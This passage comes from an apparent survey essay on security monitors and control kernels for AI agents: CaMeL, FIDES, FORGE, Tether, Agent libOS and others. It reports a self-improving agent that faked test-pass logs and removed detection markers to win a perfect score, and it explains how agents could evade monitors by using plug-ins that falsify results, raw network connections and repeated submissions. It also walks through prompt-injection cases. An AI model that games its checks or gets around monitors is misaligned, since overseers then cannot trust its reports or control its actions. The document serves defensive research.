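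The monitor, a browser extension, still needs a description of what each request does. The site's developers supply this in an "agent sitemap", which matches requests to named actions such as "view cart" and "place order". Rules refer to these names. One rule lets an agent place an order on Amazon only if the total is at most $50. The order request doesn't contain the total, so the extension has to read it from the checkout page. It also has to slow the agent down so that the total is up to date, and it needs a counter to stop the agent from placing two orders of $49.

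Meng and colleagues tested the extension on GitLab with 12 scripts that simulated a completely hijacked agent trying, for example, to delete projects or steal access tokens. The rules allowed only reading and writing issues, which are GitLab's discussion threads, and the extension blocked all 12 attacks. Pages took 7% to 15% longer to load. Every script attempted something the rules forbade, so the experiment tested how well the extension enforced the rules but not whether the rules were adequate. For example, the rules would have allowed an agent to post a secret in a comment.

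Developers must revise the sitemap when they add a new kind of request or change what an existing one does. If they forget to revise it after changing an existing request, the old rule still permits that request, even though it now does something different. Where the sitemap is incomplete or wrong, the user has only the protection of an ordinary browser. The extension also doesn't cover WebSockets, a type of connection that many sites use for live updates, so if a site moves a function to a WebSocket, the extension can no longer monitor it.

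The developers who change a website's software can also maintain its sitemap. At the web shop, the agent changes the software, so if it also maintained the description of what each request does, the core would depend on the agent's account of its own actions.

*Kairos* makes the opposite trade-off. Its boundary covers every path that its assumptions allow for, but the monitor receives only file names, network destinations and content there. Many rules that would be easy to write about named tools can't be expressed in those terms, so the effects they would have settled go to the oracle, a language model that has to work out what the agent is doing, partly from text that an attacker may have written. The adaptive attacks that still succeeded used tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, and the oracle treated the document's instructions as the user's. The paper regards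 checks on tools and checks at the boundary as complementary, which seems right, since each covers some of what the other misses.

### What "may run tests" permits

The web shop's agent has to test its work, so its entry for the test runner in the core's access table is "run". The company reads this entry as "may run tests". On the first day, the entry let the agent start a fixed program that ran the project's tests and recorded the results. Now that the test runner loads plug-ins from the agent's workspace, the same entry lets the agent run any code with the test runner's rights, but the core still receives the same request as before.

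Suppose a plug-in sends the live site's settings to an outside address. A core that checks tool calls receives only "run tests" and permits it. A core at the edge of a sandbox containing both the agent and the test runner receives a request to an unfamiliar address, which it could refuse. But if the plug-in instead records failed tests as passed, even that core receives only an ordinary change to a results file in the workspace, which the first rule permits.

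Christodorescu and colleagues note that plug-ins have long been a security problem, and that the usual solution is a second boundary between the main program and the code it loads. Browsers confine the scripts on web pages this way. The company could run the test runner inside the agent's sandbox with no rights beyond the agent's own. The permission "may run tests" would then never let the agent do more than it already could, whatever plug-ins it wrote, and nobody would have to understand the plug-ins to be sure of this. The test runner would lose access to the live site's settings, so the company would have to supply a harmless copy for tests that need them.

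The human who approves deployments relies on the test results, but the sandbox doesn't make them trustworthy. An approval used to mean that a person had seen a build pass its tests, but now it means only that they have seen a file recording a pass, which the agent's own code may have written. To restore the old meaning, the company needs a second test runner that loads none of the agent's plug-ins and that the agent can't alter. Someone also has to read the tests, because the agent may have written those too.

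## Rule-based monitors around a language model

Something must still decide what may cross the boundary around an agent. At the web shop, ordinary code can check all three rules, because each concerns a folder, a key or a signature. Other rules depend on what a text means, and a language model is the obvious tool for applying them. But nobody can check a language model completely, so a core that contains one doesn't meet Anderson's third requirement.

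### A trusted part that is right 99% of the time

Christodorescu and colleagues point out that in many agents the model is already part of the trusted computing base (TCB). If developers train a model never to reveal a password and add no other safeguard, the system's security depends on that training. Older TCBs consist of parts that behave predictably. For example, a processor can mark a region of memory as data and then never run anything in it as a program. A model's behaviour varies with its input and often with chance, so training makes a violation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

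Suppose a model serves as the monitor and wrongly permits 1% of bad requests. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n bad requests gets through is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

This comes to 63% for 100 attempts and 99.996% for 1,000. An attacker needs only 69 attempts for an even chance.

The 1% miss rate is an average over a set of test requests, so an attacker who searches for the misses can succeed more often. Suppose the monitor catches everything except requests in one unusual format, which made up 1% of the test. Anyone who discovers the format gets through every time. Christodorescu and colleagues add that models turn text into points in a continuous space, which lets attackers use optimisation software to find inputs that look harmless but get a bad action approved. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) cites adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues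 that got past twelve recent defences.

The formula can also overstate the danger. A monitor that refuses a request once may refuse every copy of it, and the overseers can react to failed attempts. If the company shuts the agent down after five refusals, an attacker who tries at random succeeds with probability 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%. But this limit works only if the monitor rarely refuses harmless requests, since those refusals would also lead to shutdowns.

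Christodorescu and colleagues think it may be impossible to build provable defences on a probabilistic trusted computing base (TCB), and they recommend correcting the model with deterministic information from outside it. Several recent designs go further and remove the model from the decision.

### CaMeL: a plan made before reading anything untrusted

One of these designs is CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025. Suppose the company asks its agent to tell the author of review 4127 that a refund is coming, using the email address in the review. In CaMeL, this request becomes a short program:

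```
review  = read_review(4127)
address = ask_reader("Which email address does this give?", review)
send_email(address, "Your refund is on its way")
```

Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how the parts work together:

1. A planning model reads the trusted request and writes the program in a restricted form of Python. It never reads the review.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
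3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to a second, quarantined model. This model has no tools and returns its answer in a fixed format, here an email address.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with who may read it. The address inherits the review's label.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that receives the tool's name, the arguments and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny".

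CaMeL calls these labels "capabilities", but they are closer to provenance records than to seL4's unforgeable tokens.

A hidden instruction in the review, such as "deploy build 42", has no effect because the program has no line that deploys anything. Untrusted text can affect which branch of the program runs, but it can't add a new one. It can still change the data the program uses. For example, a review could cause the quarantined model to return an attacker's address, and the program would send the email there. Only the policy can prevent this, for instance by requiring that recipients come from the shop's customer records. That requirement would also block emails to an honest customer who gave a new address.

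Neither model decides whether a call may go ahead, so the component that does can be deterministic. Safety still depends on the planning model, though, because CaMeL protects it from outside text but not from its own mistakes or any aims of its own. If it writes a harmful plan, fixing that plan doesn't help, so the policies are the only remaining defence and must be strict enough to work alone.

#### Security and tasks completed

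*SecureClaw* (2026) tested CaMeL's released code on AgentDojo, the set of simulated office tasks that *Kairos* also used. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 tasks without an attack (30%) and 195 of 629 under attack (31%). SecureClaw's own system completed 59 tasks without an attack and 356 under attack. These results may understate what CaMeL can do, because the testers built a competing system and ran CaMeL through an adapter. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's reduction in task completion in earlier AgentDojo tests as comparatively modest.

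The choice of model makes a large difference. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested CaMeL and another defence, DRIFT, with five models against standard and automatically generated attacks. Depending on the defence and the model, between 0% and 6.4% of attacks succeeded, and the agents completed between 26% and 67% of tasks when not under attack.

Even if none of 629 independent attempts succeeded, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.5%, at 95% confidence. CaMeL's design is better evidence for it, because an attacker can't make the interpreter run a line that isn't in the program.

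A system that fixes its plan in advance completes fewer tasks because the planner has to foresee everything that might happen. This gets harder as the work becomes more open-ended. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that the average plan had 4.9 tool calls and 3.7 branches for AgentDojo, but 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches for operating a desktop computer. On average, 24.2 of the desktop plan's branches depended on a language model's answer. An attacker may be able to influence each of these answers by putting something on the screen, so a longer plan gives the attacker more paths to choose from, even though the plan already contains all of them.

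#### Checking the plan before it runs

Schneider's limits don't apply to tools that analyse a program's code. CaMeL's fixed plan also gives such tools a program to analyse, which an ordinary agent doesn't.

Nikolaou and colleagues use this to enforce rules such as "every incident ticket must be resolved or escalated before the agent finishes". Their extension turns the plan into a diagram of states and possible steps. A program called a model checker then checks every path through the diagram against the rule. If a path breaks the rule, the planning model gets that path as feedback and tries again. No tool has run by then, so there is nothing to undo. The extension treats a loop as if it might run any number of times, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

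The check covers what the plan does but not what its tools do. A plan passes if it calls the deploy service only after an approval, even if the deploy service has started handling build names differently.

#### When one agent calls another

Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL's protection can fail when several protected agents work together. In their test, a coordinator agent received the user's request, a second agent could query a database of job applicants, and a third could send emails and Slack messages. The user asked the system to send Julie a summary of the applicants on Slack. The researchers had hidden an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address.

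The first two agents correctly treated the text as untrusted data, which their planning models never read. But the coordinator then put the summary into its request to the third agent. That agent treats the coordinator's requests as trusted instructions, so its planning model read the hidden text and added an email to its plan. The email sent the applicants' data to the outside address, even though every agent had followed CaMeL's rules. The researchers had configured no policies. A fixed list of permitted recipients would have stopped the email, but a policy based on labels might not have, because the text lost its untrusted label when it passed to the third agent.

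Their repair, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two channels for communicating, one for trusted instructions and one for untrusted values that keep their labels. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Agents completed fewer tasks with multi-CaMeL, but the drop was smaller with stronger models. The 0.2% average is misleading because the researchers had already built an attack that got past CaMeL in each agent.

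For an oversight kernel, the failure matters more than the repair. If a company connects a second protected agent to the first, the guarantee it had for the first agent doesn't extend to the pair, even though neither agent's interpreter or policies have changed.

### FIDES: labels without a fixed plan

Some tasks can't be fully planned in advance. An agent told to "complete the tasks due today" must read the to-do list before it can choose its tools. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft design in which the model still chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one.

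FIDES labels all data as trusted or untrusted and as public or confidential. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES can store the text in a variable and give the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it, or have a quarantined model answer a question about it from a limited set of answers. If the main model reads the text itself, its whole context becomes untrusted, and a deterministic policy engine refuses consequential actions from then on.

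With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. With the policy checks switched off, attacks succeeded against every planner in the study, including FIDES. So the policy checks provide the security, and hiding text in variables reduces the number of tasks they prevent the agent from completing. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1.

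### Rules over the history of a run

CaMeL and FIDES both change how the agent plans. Another approach leaves the agent alone and puts a monitor around it. In February 2026, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, presented FORGE, a monitor whose rules are in Datalog, a simple logic language from database research. The web shop could use it to stop customers' text from influencing a deployment:

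```
Outside(e) :- CustomerText(e).
Outside(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), Outside(d).
Deny(a)    :- Deployment(a), Outside(a).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if", and the comma means "and". An event counts as outside influence if it is a customer's text or depends on another event that counts. The second rule refers to itself, so it follows chains of dependence of any length. Datalog always reaches an answer and gives the same answer for the same facts.

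FORGE gets the facts by recording each message, tool call and result in a graph, with an arrow from each event to the later events it may have influenced. It assumes that a model's reply depends on every message in the model's history, rather than trying to work out which parts the model used. This lets a deterministic monitor work with an unpredictable model, but it also means that once the agent reads a customer review, that review counts as an influence on everything the agent does afterwards in that session.

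#### What FORGE guarantees

If the policy derives a denial for an action, the action never runs. Palumbo and colleagues base this guarantee on FORGE's construction, without a machine-checked proof. It holds only if FORGE intercepts every relevant action and gives the policy accurate facts. To meet these conditions, FORGE wraps particular functions in the agent's software, such as those that call tools and send web requests. Code that opens a raw network connection bypasses these wrappers. If the web shop's helper tool did that, the guarantee would no longer cover the tool, even though FORGE itself hadn't changed.

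Palumbo and colleagues ran two policies on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent. The FIDES policy blocks consequential actions once the context contains untrusted text. Their own policy checks, for each action, whether the user asked for its effect and where its target came from. In all the configurations below, the agent also received a reminder of the user's request after each batch of tool results.

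| Protection | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder only | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| Reminder and a model-chosen list of tools | 3.1% | 73.4% |
| Reminder and the FIDES policy in FORGE | 0.6% | 33.2% |
| Reminder and FORGE's own policy | 0.9% | 62.5% |

The two policies are about equally secure, but the more detailed one lets the agent do nearly twice as much work. The test ran the FIDES policy with AgentDojo's standard agent instead of the FIDES planner, so the policy's low figure doesn't measure FIDES as a whole. The table counts some attacks as successes because the agent attempted a forbidden call, even though FORGE blocked it. Without those, the attack success rate was 0.3% for the FIDES policy and 0.2% for FORGE's own. The remaining successes were in the agent's final written answer, which FORGE didn't check.

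Rules don't always reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. On an airline customer service benchmark, agents completed 81.5% of tasks with FORGE, a rule-based monitor, and 74.7% without it. When FORGE refuses an action, it tells the agent why, so the agent can correct itself. The median check took less than a millisecond.

### Tether: a policy engine with machine-checked proofs

FORGE can follow only the events that reach its wrappers. *Kairos* covers more paths but receives less information about what each event means. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, Google DeepMind, November 2026) tries to recover the meaning of a command from its effects.

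Tether first runs each command in a disposable layer over the real files and holds back any network requests. It records the command's system calls (its requests to the operating system), infers a list of simple actions from them, such as "read", "copy" and "upload", and checks these actions against the policy. If the policy permits them all, Tether applies the changes to the real files and sends the network requests. Otherwise it discards both. When the agent runs a script, Tether therefore checks what the script does, not just the command that starts it.

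Each file r has a label L(r), from "public" up to "secret", and the agent's own context has a label T. In slightly simplified form, actions change the labels as follows, where "max" picks the more restrictive label:

- Reading r changes T to max(T, L(r)).
- Writing to r changes L(r) to max(L(r), T).
- Copying r to q changes L(q) to L(r).

A rule might then permit an upload of r only if max(T, L(r)) is "public". In Sistla and colleagues' example, an agent uploads a harmless status report, copies a sensitive inventory over it, and runs the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second because overwriting the report changed its label.

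#### What the proofs cover

Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy language in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. They proved that adding a permissive rule can't override a refusal, that no other rule can bypass a required policy, that the order of the rules makes no difference, and that a refused action leaves the labels unchanged.

They also proved seven properties of the 24-rule policy used in their tests, including that secret data never leaves the local machine. The proofs cover every sequence of actions, however long. Using a language model to write the proofs doesn't weaken them, because Lean checks every step. A core can therefore use an untrusted model for difficult work if a small program can check the result.

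The theorems are about lists of simple actions, and the translation from system calls to those actions has no proof. Tether's TCB includes that translation as well as the operating system, the software that traces system calls and the network proxy. The researchers tested the translation by generating random series of file operations, carrying them out in different ways and comparing Tether's decisions with the correct ones. They also had a model try to get past Tether. Its attacks succeeded 40% of the time against the first version and never against the third, after the researchers had fixed gaps such as missing support for hard links, which give one file several names. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues similarly found that the mistakes in verified distributed systems were mostly in the code around the proven part.

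#### What the tests measured

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks. Tether blocked all 344 attacks within its scope and wrongly blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless runs (4.7%). In 17 of those 74, the agent had run a command, such as a search of the whole disk, that read secret files unnecessarily.

For comparison, the researchers tested Auto Mode, in which a language model reviews the commands of the coding agent Claude Code. It caught 91.6% of the same attacks and wrongly blocked 9.7% of harmless runs. When they gave it Tether's policy as text, it wrongly blocked fewer harmless runs (3.5%) but caught fewer attacks (89.2%). It missed attacks inside scripts and sometimes judged the same run differently on a second try.

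Tether's perfect score may not hold on unfamiliar tasks, because the researchers improved the policy by repeatedly trying it on benchmark runs. The 344 attacks also exclude any that used a database or left a program running in the background. Tether can block such actions but can't yet follow data through them, which would be a serious restriction for a web shop. Even with a low rate of false alarms, most of the runs Tether stops would be harmless if attacks are rare. If one run in 1,000 is an attack, Tether would stop that run and about 47 harmless ones.

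The most important exclusion is what Sistla and colleagues call semantic attacks, which break no rule about files, labels or network addresses. For example, an agent might put a deliberate flaw into code it has permission to edit. By their count, 28.2% of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other could be judged only by understanding the content, which no formal monitor can do.

### Comparison with an agent that ignores injected instructions

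Rules about labels require someone to specify which information may go where. Dongol's November 2026 paper avoids this requirement by comparing two agents under the same monitor. One uses a language model that may obey instructions in untrusted text. The other, the reference agent, carries out the same plan with a model that never obeys such instructions. The first agent is "relatively secure" if an attacker can learn nothing from it that they couldn't learn from the reference agent.

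Let O(s, m) be what the attacker observes when the user's private data is s and the attacker sends the message m, and let O*(s, m) be the same for the reference agent. Relative security requires, for any two possible values s and s′ of the private data:

if O(s, m) ≠ O(s′, m) for some m, then O*(s, m′) ≠ O*(s′, m′) for some m′.

Suppose a user wants an agent to send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. An attacker who gets the calendar through a hidden instruction gains nothing, since he could have gotten it by asking for a meeting. But if the hidden instruction also gets the agent to send a password reset code, the agent isn't relatively secure, because no message makes the reference agent reveal that code.

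Dongol's main result is that every plan is relatively secure if the monitor sets up a "fence". This means that the monitor withdraws every tool an injected instruction could use, does so no later than the first time the agent reads untrusted text, and never gives the tools back. The proof, verified by the proof checker Isabelle/HOL, holds regardless of which text the model treats as an instruction. It assumes that each injected instruction causes a single tool call, that the times at which the model obeys are fixed in advance, and that the attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing.

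If the agent reads an attacker's email, then a secret, and only then loses its ability to send messages, it can send the secret before the restriction takes effect.

Dongol also compares two kinds of approval. If a user approves "the next email", an injected instruction can use that approval to send private data. If she approves the exact text, the attacker can learn only whether the private data matches it, and only by timing the reply. Each of the web shop's approvals is for a named build, so they are the safer kind as long as the deploy service deploys that build.

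The theorem leaves out much of what the shop's owners worry about. It covers only leaks, so it doesn't rule out an injected instruction that deploys the wrong build without revealing anything. It doesn't apply to agents that choose each step as they go, as most coding agents do, because without a fixed plan there is no reference agent to compare them with. It also excludes a model that decides when to obey by looking at a secret. And a monitor that refuses everything passes, because the reference agent runs under the same monitor and can't do anything either.

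### When judgement enters the core

Unlike designs that keep models out of the deciding part, *AgentKernel* (September 2026) puts two language-model classifiers in its TCB. One decides whether incoming text is an attempt to manipulate the agent, and the other decides whether an unclear action fits the user's goal. *AgentKernel* acknowledges that the TCB "has not been minimized", that nobody has yet measured how well the classifiers withstand attack in this role, and that formal proofs and realistic tests are still to come. It suggests that stricter deterministic checks might make the second classifier unnecessary.

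AgentKernel backs up its classifiers with hard limits. Before a tool starts, the kernel lists the files and network addresses the tool may use, and the operating system enforces that list. But a classifier's judgement can affect the list, and if that judgement is wrong, the operating system will enforce the wrong list. The damage still can't go beyond the limits in the agent's signed identity card, so the choice of those limits matters more than the classifier's accuracy.

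A core loses more or less assurance depending on what the model inside it can do. Let R be the set of actions that exact rules permit, D the set the rules leave undecided, and J the set the model approves.

| What the model does | Actions that can take effect | What holds even if the model is always wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Can only refuse | R ∩ J | Nothing outside R takes effect |
| Decides the unclear cases | R ∪ (D ∩ J) | Nothing outside R or D takes effect |
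| Supplies facts to the rules | Depends on its answers | Only what the rules ensure for every possible answer |

If a model can only refuse, a company can add it to a proven core without reducing security. The model may block useful work, and an attacker might trick it into doing so, but every theorem about R still holds.

*Kairos* leaves the unclear cases, the actions in D, to its model. Its decisions on these actions are backed by a measured error rate instead of a proof, so the chance of at least one mistake grows with repeated attempts. The people who write the rules can limit the harm by keeping an action out of D if a mistake about it would be unacceptable.

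The last arrangement, in which the rules rely on a classifier, is the easiest to overlook because the rules still look exact. FORGE lets a Datalog rule call a classifier, and Sistla and colleagues suggest that classifiers could supply Tether with actions it can't infer itself. A theorem such as "no secret data leaves the machine" would then mean "no data that the classifier labelled secret leaves the machine". The proof would still be correct, but the company would have to test the classifier to know how well the theorem protected secret data, and test it again whenever the classifier changed.

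A rule requires judgement when it depends on the meaning of content that the agent has to be free to write. At the web shop, the agent might add a hidden login to the checkout code while still writing only in its workspace and producing a build that passes its tests. To catch the login, someone or something has to read the code and understand it.

The company can keep that reader outside the core. A person or a model can review the build and sign an approval, and the core only has to check the signature. The core then stays small and exact, and the company can prove that nothing goes live without an approval. The reviewer remains part of the TCB, though, because a mistaken approval still puts the hidden login on the live site.

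If the reviewer is a model that misses 1% of hidden flaws, an agent that can submit 100 different versions has about a 63% chance of getting one through, or more if it learns from the refusals. The core can't judge the code, but it can count refusals and, after the fifth one, stop accepting new versions until a person has looked at the refused ones.

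## Agents that rewrite their own tools: keeping authority fixed

The monitors in the last section check what an agent does, but their designers mostly tested them on agents that stayed the same between tasks. The web shop's agent has already changed by writing a helper tool and keeping it. After six months of such changes, it may have little in common with the agent the company installed, so the core has to limit versions of the agent that nobody has seen yet.

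### What can change, and what a core can hold still

In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of 683 papers, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) divide an agent into four parts that can change: the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), its memory, its tools and skills, and the workflow that connects them. They call an agent self-evolving if its own experience updates any of these parts in a way that affects its later behaviour. Whether a core can prevent such a change depends mainly on where the part is stored and who can write there.

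| Part | Example at the web shop | Can a core hold it still? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The standing instructions the agent reads at the start | Yes, if the file is outside the workspace, though other text may still override the instructions |
| Memory | Notes on earlier deployments | Only by stopping the agent from keeping notes |
| Skills and tools | The helper tool | Yes, but then the agent can't extend itself |
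| Harness code | The loop that calls the model and runs its requests | Yes, if the agent can't write to it |
| Weights | The model itself | Yes, if the company runs the model; otherwise the provider can replace it |

An agent can change a lot even when its model's weights are fixed. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (Jiang, 2026) separates agents that retrain their model from agents that change only their memory, tools or interface. A company that rents its model from a provider will usually have the second kind.

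*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes keeping an improvement from changing the procedure that produces and judges improvements. The judging procedure is the first thing to protect from the agent's edits, because an agent that can change it can make any later change pass.

Freezing everything in the table would be safest, but it would give up the benefits of an agent that improves. The alternative is to let most of these parts change without changing what the agent is allowed to do.

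### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A Gödel machine is a hypothetical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the idea, but nobody can produce such proofs for a realistic AI system. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system starts with one simple coding agent and repeats these steps:

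1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier versions. A high score raises a version's chance of selection and a large number of offspring lowers it, but every version has some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent writes the feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts a set of coding tasks, first 10 and then more if it does well.
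5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

The model's weights stayed frozen, so only the harness and tools evolved. After 80 rounds, or about two weeks, the share of tasks solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The first agent could only view or replace whole files. Its descendants could view selected lines, replace exact pieces of text, and choose the best of several attempts at a task.

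These improvements also worked with a different model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one 59.5%. Current agents do far better, but here the success rate tripled without any change to the model's weights, so overseers who watched only for new models would have missed the increase.

#### Gaming the score

The developers also found the system gaming its objectives. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by Sakana AI, which built the system with a university laboratory, describes an agent that wrote a log showing that tests had passed when it had never run them. The false log became part of the agent's context, so the agent later treated its changes as tested.

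The developers then asked the system to fix this habit. They scored each version with a function that detected false reports by checking for special markers in the agent's records. Many versions improved. Some instead removed the markers, despite explicit instructions not to, and one of these got a perfect score.

The scoring function stopped working, even though nobody had altered it, because it depended on markers that the agent could edit. The web shop's approvals have the same weakness, since they depend on a results file that the agent's plug-ins can write to. Sakana AI caught the scoring problem because the system kept a record of every change.

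The agents couldn't change the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive, and every agent ran in a sandbox with a time limit. Newer systems may leave less time for inspection. According to the 2026 survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while it is running, so the agent can use a new tool before anyone has examined it.

### Agent libOS: what an agent can ask for and what it may affect

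Yingqi Zhang of Tsinghua University, who did not work on the Darwin Gödel Machine, designed a runtime for agents that change in this way. A runtime is the software layer in which programs run and through which they reach files, networks and people. In *Agent libOS*, Zhang (2026) observes that many agent systems treat a tool's presence in the model's list as permission to use it. In those systems, an agent that can add tools to its list can give itself new rights.

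Agent libOS separates what the model can ask for from what the agent has the right to do. The action surface, A, is everything the model can currently ask for, including built-in tools, skills, tools it wrote itself and remote services. The capability set, C, contains the agent's rights. The manifest, M, can set a ceiling for the current task. The host, meaning the people and trusted software that set up the runtime, controls the manifest and the initial rights.

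#### The admission rule

When an agent's process p makes a request r, the runtime carries it out only if six conditions hold together:

```
OpAdmit(p, r) = live(p) ∧ cap(C, r) ∧ ceiling(M, r)
                ∧ policyOrHuman(p, r) ∧ budget(p, r) ∧ primitive(r)
```

The symbol ∧ means "and". The conditions are:

- **live:** p is a running process that the runtime knows.
- **cap:** p has a capability that covers the request.
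- **ceiling:** the request is within any limits the host set for this task.
- **policyOrHuman:** a fixed policy allows the request or a human has approved it.
- **budget:** p has enough of its allowance left, for example of tool calls or processor time.
- **primitive:** the request goes through one of the runtime's basic operations, such as writing a file, which identifies the exact resource before acting.

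None of these conditions can make up for another. An agent that lacks the capability can't act even with a human's approval, and an agent with a broad capability still can't exceed a narrow ceiling. Tymshare's operating system, by contrast, accepted either of the compiler's two sources of authority as sufficient.

A second rule covers data that leaves the system. The runtime labels data by source and sensitivity, and the host keeps a register of what each recipient may receive. If a recipient isn't cleared for some sensitive data, a human may be able to release that exact content once. An operation that sends data out must satisfy both rules.

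#### Growth in tools without growth in rights

The central invariant is that a larger action surface doesn't bring larger rights with it. Let Δ⁺ stand for growth, or for the loosening of a ceiling, and let C_ext be the agent's rights over resources that already exist or lie outside its process. Then

Δ⁺A ⇏ Δ⁺C_ext and Δ⁺A ⇏ Δ⁺M

where ⇏ means "does not imply". The runtime applies this to each way an agent can extend itself. Loading a skill may show the agent more tools, but it grants none of the capabilities those tools need. A child process can receive its parent's rights or fewer. If an agent restores an earlier saved state, rights that the host has since revoked stay revoked.

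Tools that the agent writes run in a separate program that can reach the runtime in only one way. Each file operation or network call they make that way goes through the same checks as a call from a built-in tool. This would close the gap at the web shop, where the core received only a request to run the helper script. The gap would return if the company also let the agent run ordinary programs from a command line, because those programs can act with the full rights of the user's account.

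The invariant has deliberate exceptions. An agent that creates an object can receive rights over it, much as in the take-grant model, and the runtime may set up a new private workspace. The host can also grant more rights later. Having a new tool does not automatically give the agent any of these.

Zhang uses "authority" for what Miller and Shapiro call permission, the things a process may do directly. Authority in the wider sense can still grow. When the deploy service began to read build names from the agent's workspace, the agent gained influence over the live site, though its capabilities stayed the same. Agent libOS would not have prevented this, since it doesn't control what a trusted recipient does with the requests or data it receives.

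#### A large trusted base

Agent libOS has a large trusted computing base (TCB). It includes the runtime's managers, the host's set-up code, the services that carry out file and network operations, any trusted add-on modules, the Python interpreter, the database and the operating system. It also includes a human operator when they approve a request. If the company uses the optional graphical interface, the TCB also includes that program and all the software it depends on.

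Nobody could check all of this completely, so the design falls short of Anderson's third requirement. Zhang doesn't present it as a secure sandbox, and recommends stronger isolation, such as containers or small virtual machines, for components that need it. The admission rule is simple enough to reason about, but enforcing it depends on a lot of code that has been tested but not proven correct.

#### What the tests measured

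Zhang ran 33 tasks in which a fixed script replaced the model's decisions. The tasks included attempts to gain rights by loading skills, writing tools and starting child processes. The table compares the full runtime with three simple alternatives and with versions that each lack one protection.

| Set-up | Unauthorised effects | Allowed actions wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| Direct calls to tools | 20 of 29 | 0 of 9 |
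| A confirmation step around each tool | 20 of 64 | 0 of 44 |
| Fixed categories of permitted tools | 20 of 29 | 15 of 24 |
| Full Agent libOS | 0 of 119 | 0 of 119 |
| Without limits on rights passed to child processes | 1 of 120 | 0 of 119 |
| Without separation of processes' memory | 2 of 121 | 0 of 119 |
| Without approval at the basic operations | 0 of 118 | 0 of 118 |

The three alternatives were deliberately simple, so their results don't measure the security of competing products. In the last row, removing the approval step let no unauthorised effect through, so we can't tell from these tasks how much the step contributes.

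Another 42 runs used a real model, all in the same configuration. Twelve of them were complete jobs, three each in code maintenance, a customer portal, research and data analysis. In the portal job, the agent had to make one partial refund and ignore an instruction planted by a customer. All 12 runs were safe and useful, but if such runs were independent, 12 successes would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to 22%, at 95% confidence.

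The remaining 30 runs compared two ways of presenting tools to the model, with 15 runs each. The agent reached the right result in every run, but these runs provide little evidence about security. The best evidence for the invariant is therefore its design, supported by the scripted tasks.

### The Unfireable Safety Kernel

Agent libOS is mainly about the rule for admitting a request. Dobrin and Chmiel (2026), in *The Unfireable Safety Kernel*, concentrate on where the component that applies the rule should run. Many safety controls run inside the agent's own program, where anything that takes over the agent can also reach the controls. A control of this kind also depends on the agent's program to call it. Dobrin and Chmiel, of the company ARYA Labs, require four properties instead:

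1. **Process separation.** The kernel is a separate program, and the agent can't write to its code, settings or stored data.
2. **A place on the only path.** Every consequential action has to pass the kernel, because the deployment provides no other route.
3. **Failing closed.** If the kernel doesn't answer or its answer is invalid, the action doesn't happen. The agent can't start without the kernel, and it stops acting if the kernel disappears.
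4. **Signed evidence kept outside.** Each permitted action enters a log that outsiders can check, and the log's chain of signatures needs a key that the kernel doesn't have.

The first two properties correspond to Anderson's requirements that a monitor be tamper-proof and always invoked. The fourth covers the case where someone has taken over the kernel. An outsider can work out what the policy should have decided for a request and compare that with the logged decision. This can expose a corrupt kernel, but only after it has allowed the request.

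Because the kernel fails closed, anyone who can overload it can stop the agent from working. Dobrin and Chmiel accept this risk and leave it to the system's operator. For a web shop, going a few hours without deployments is usually better than allowing unchecked ones for that long.

Anderson's third requirement, a mechanism small enough to verify, is not one of the four. Dobrin and Chmiel did prove one function correct for every input. It decides whether to proceed when the kernel may be unreachable, and it has only 12 possible combinations of inputs. The code that signs decisions, keeps the log and evaluates the policy was tested but not proved correct, so the assurance is much narrower than seL4's.

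#### The containment trial

ARYA Labs also makes a self-improving AI system, governed by the kernel, that proposes and applies changes to its own components. For the trial, Dobrin and Chmiel built a replica of this system and added an adversary that aimed to escape control. The adversary repeatedly tried to change the safety-critical core, which included the policy, the limits on the system's autonomy and the kernel itself. It mixed these attempts with harmless changes to other parts.

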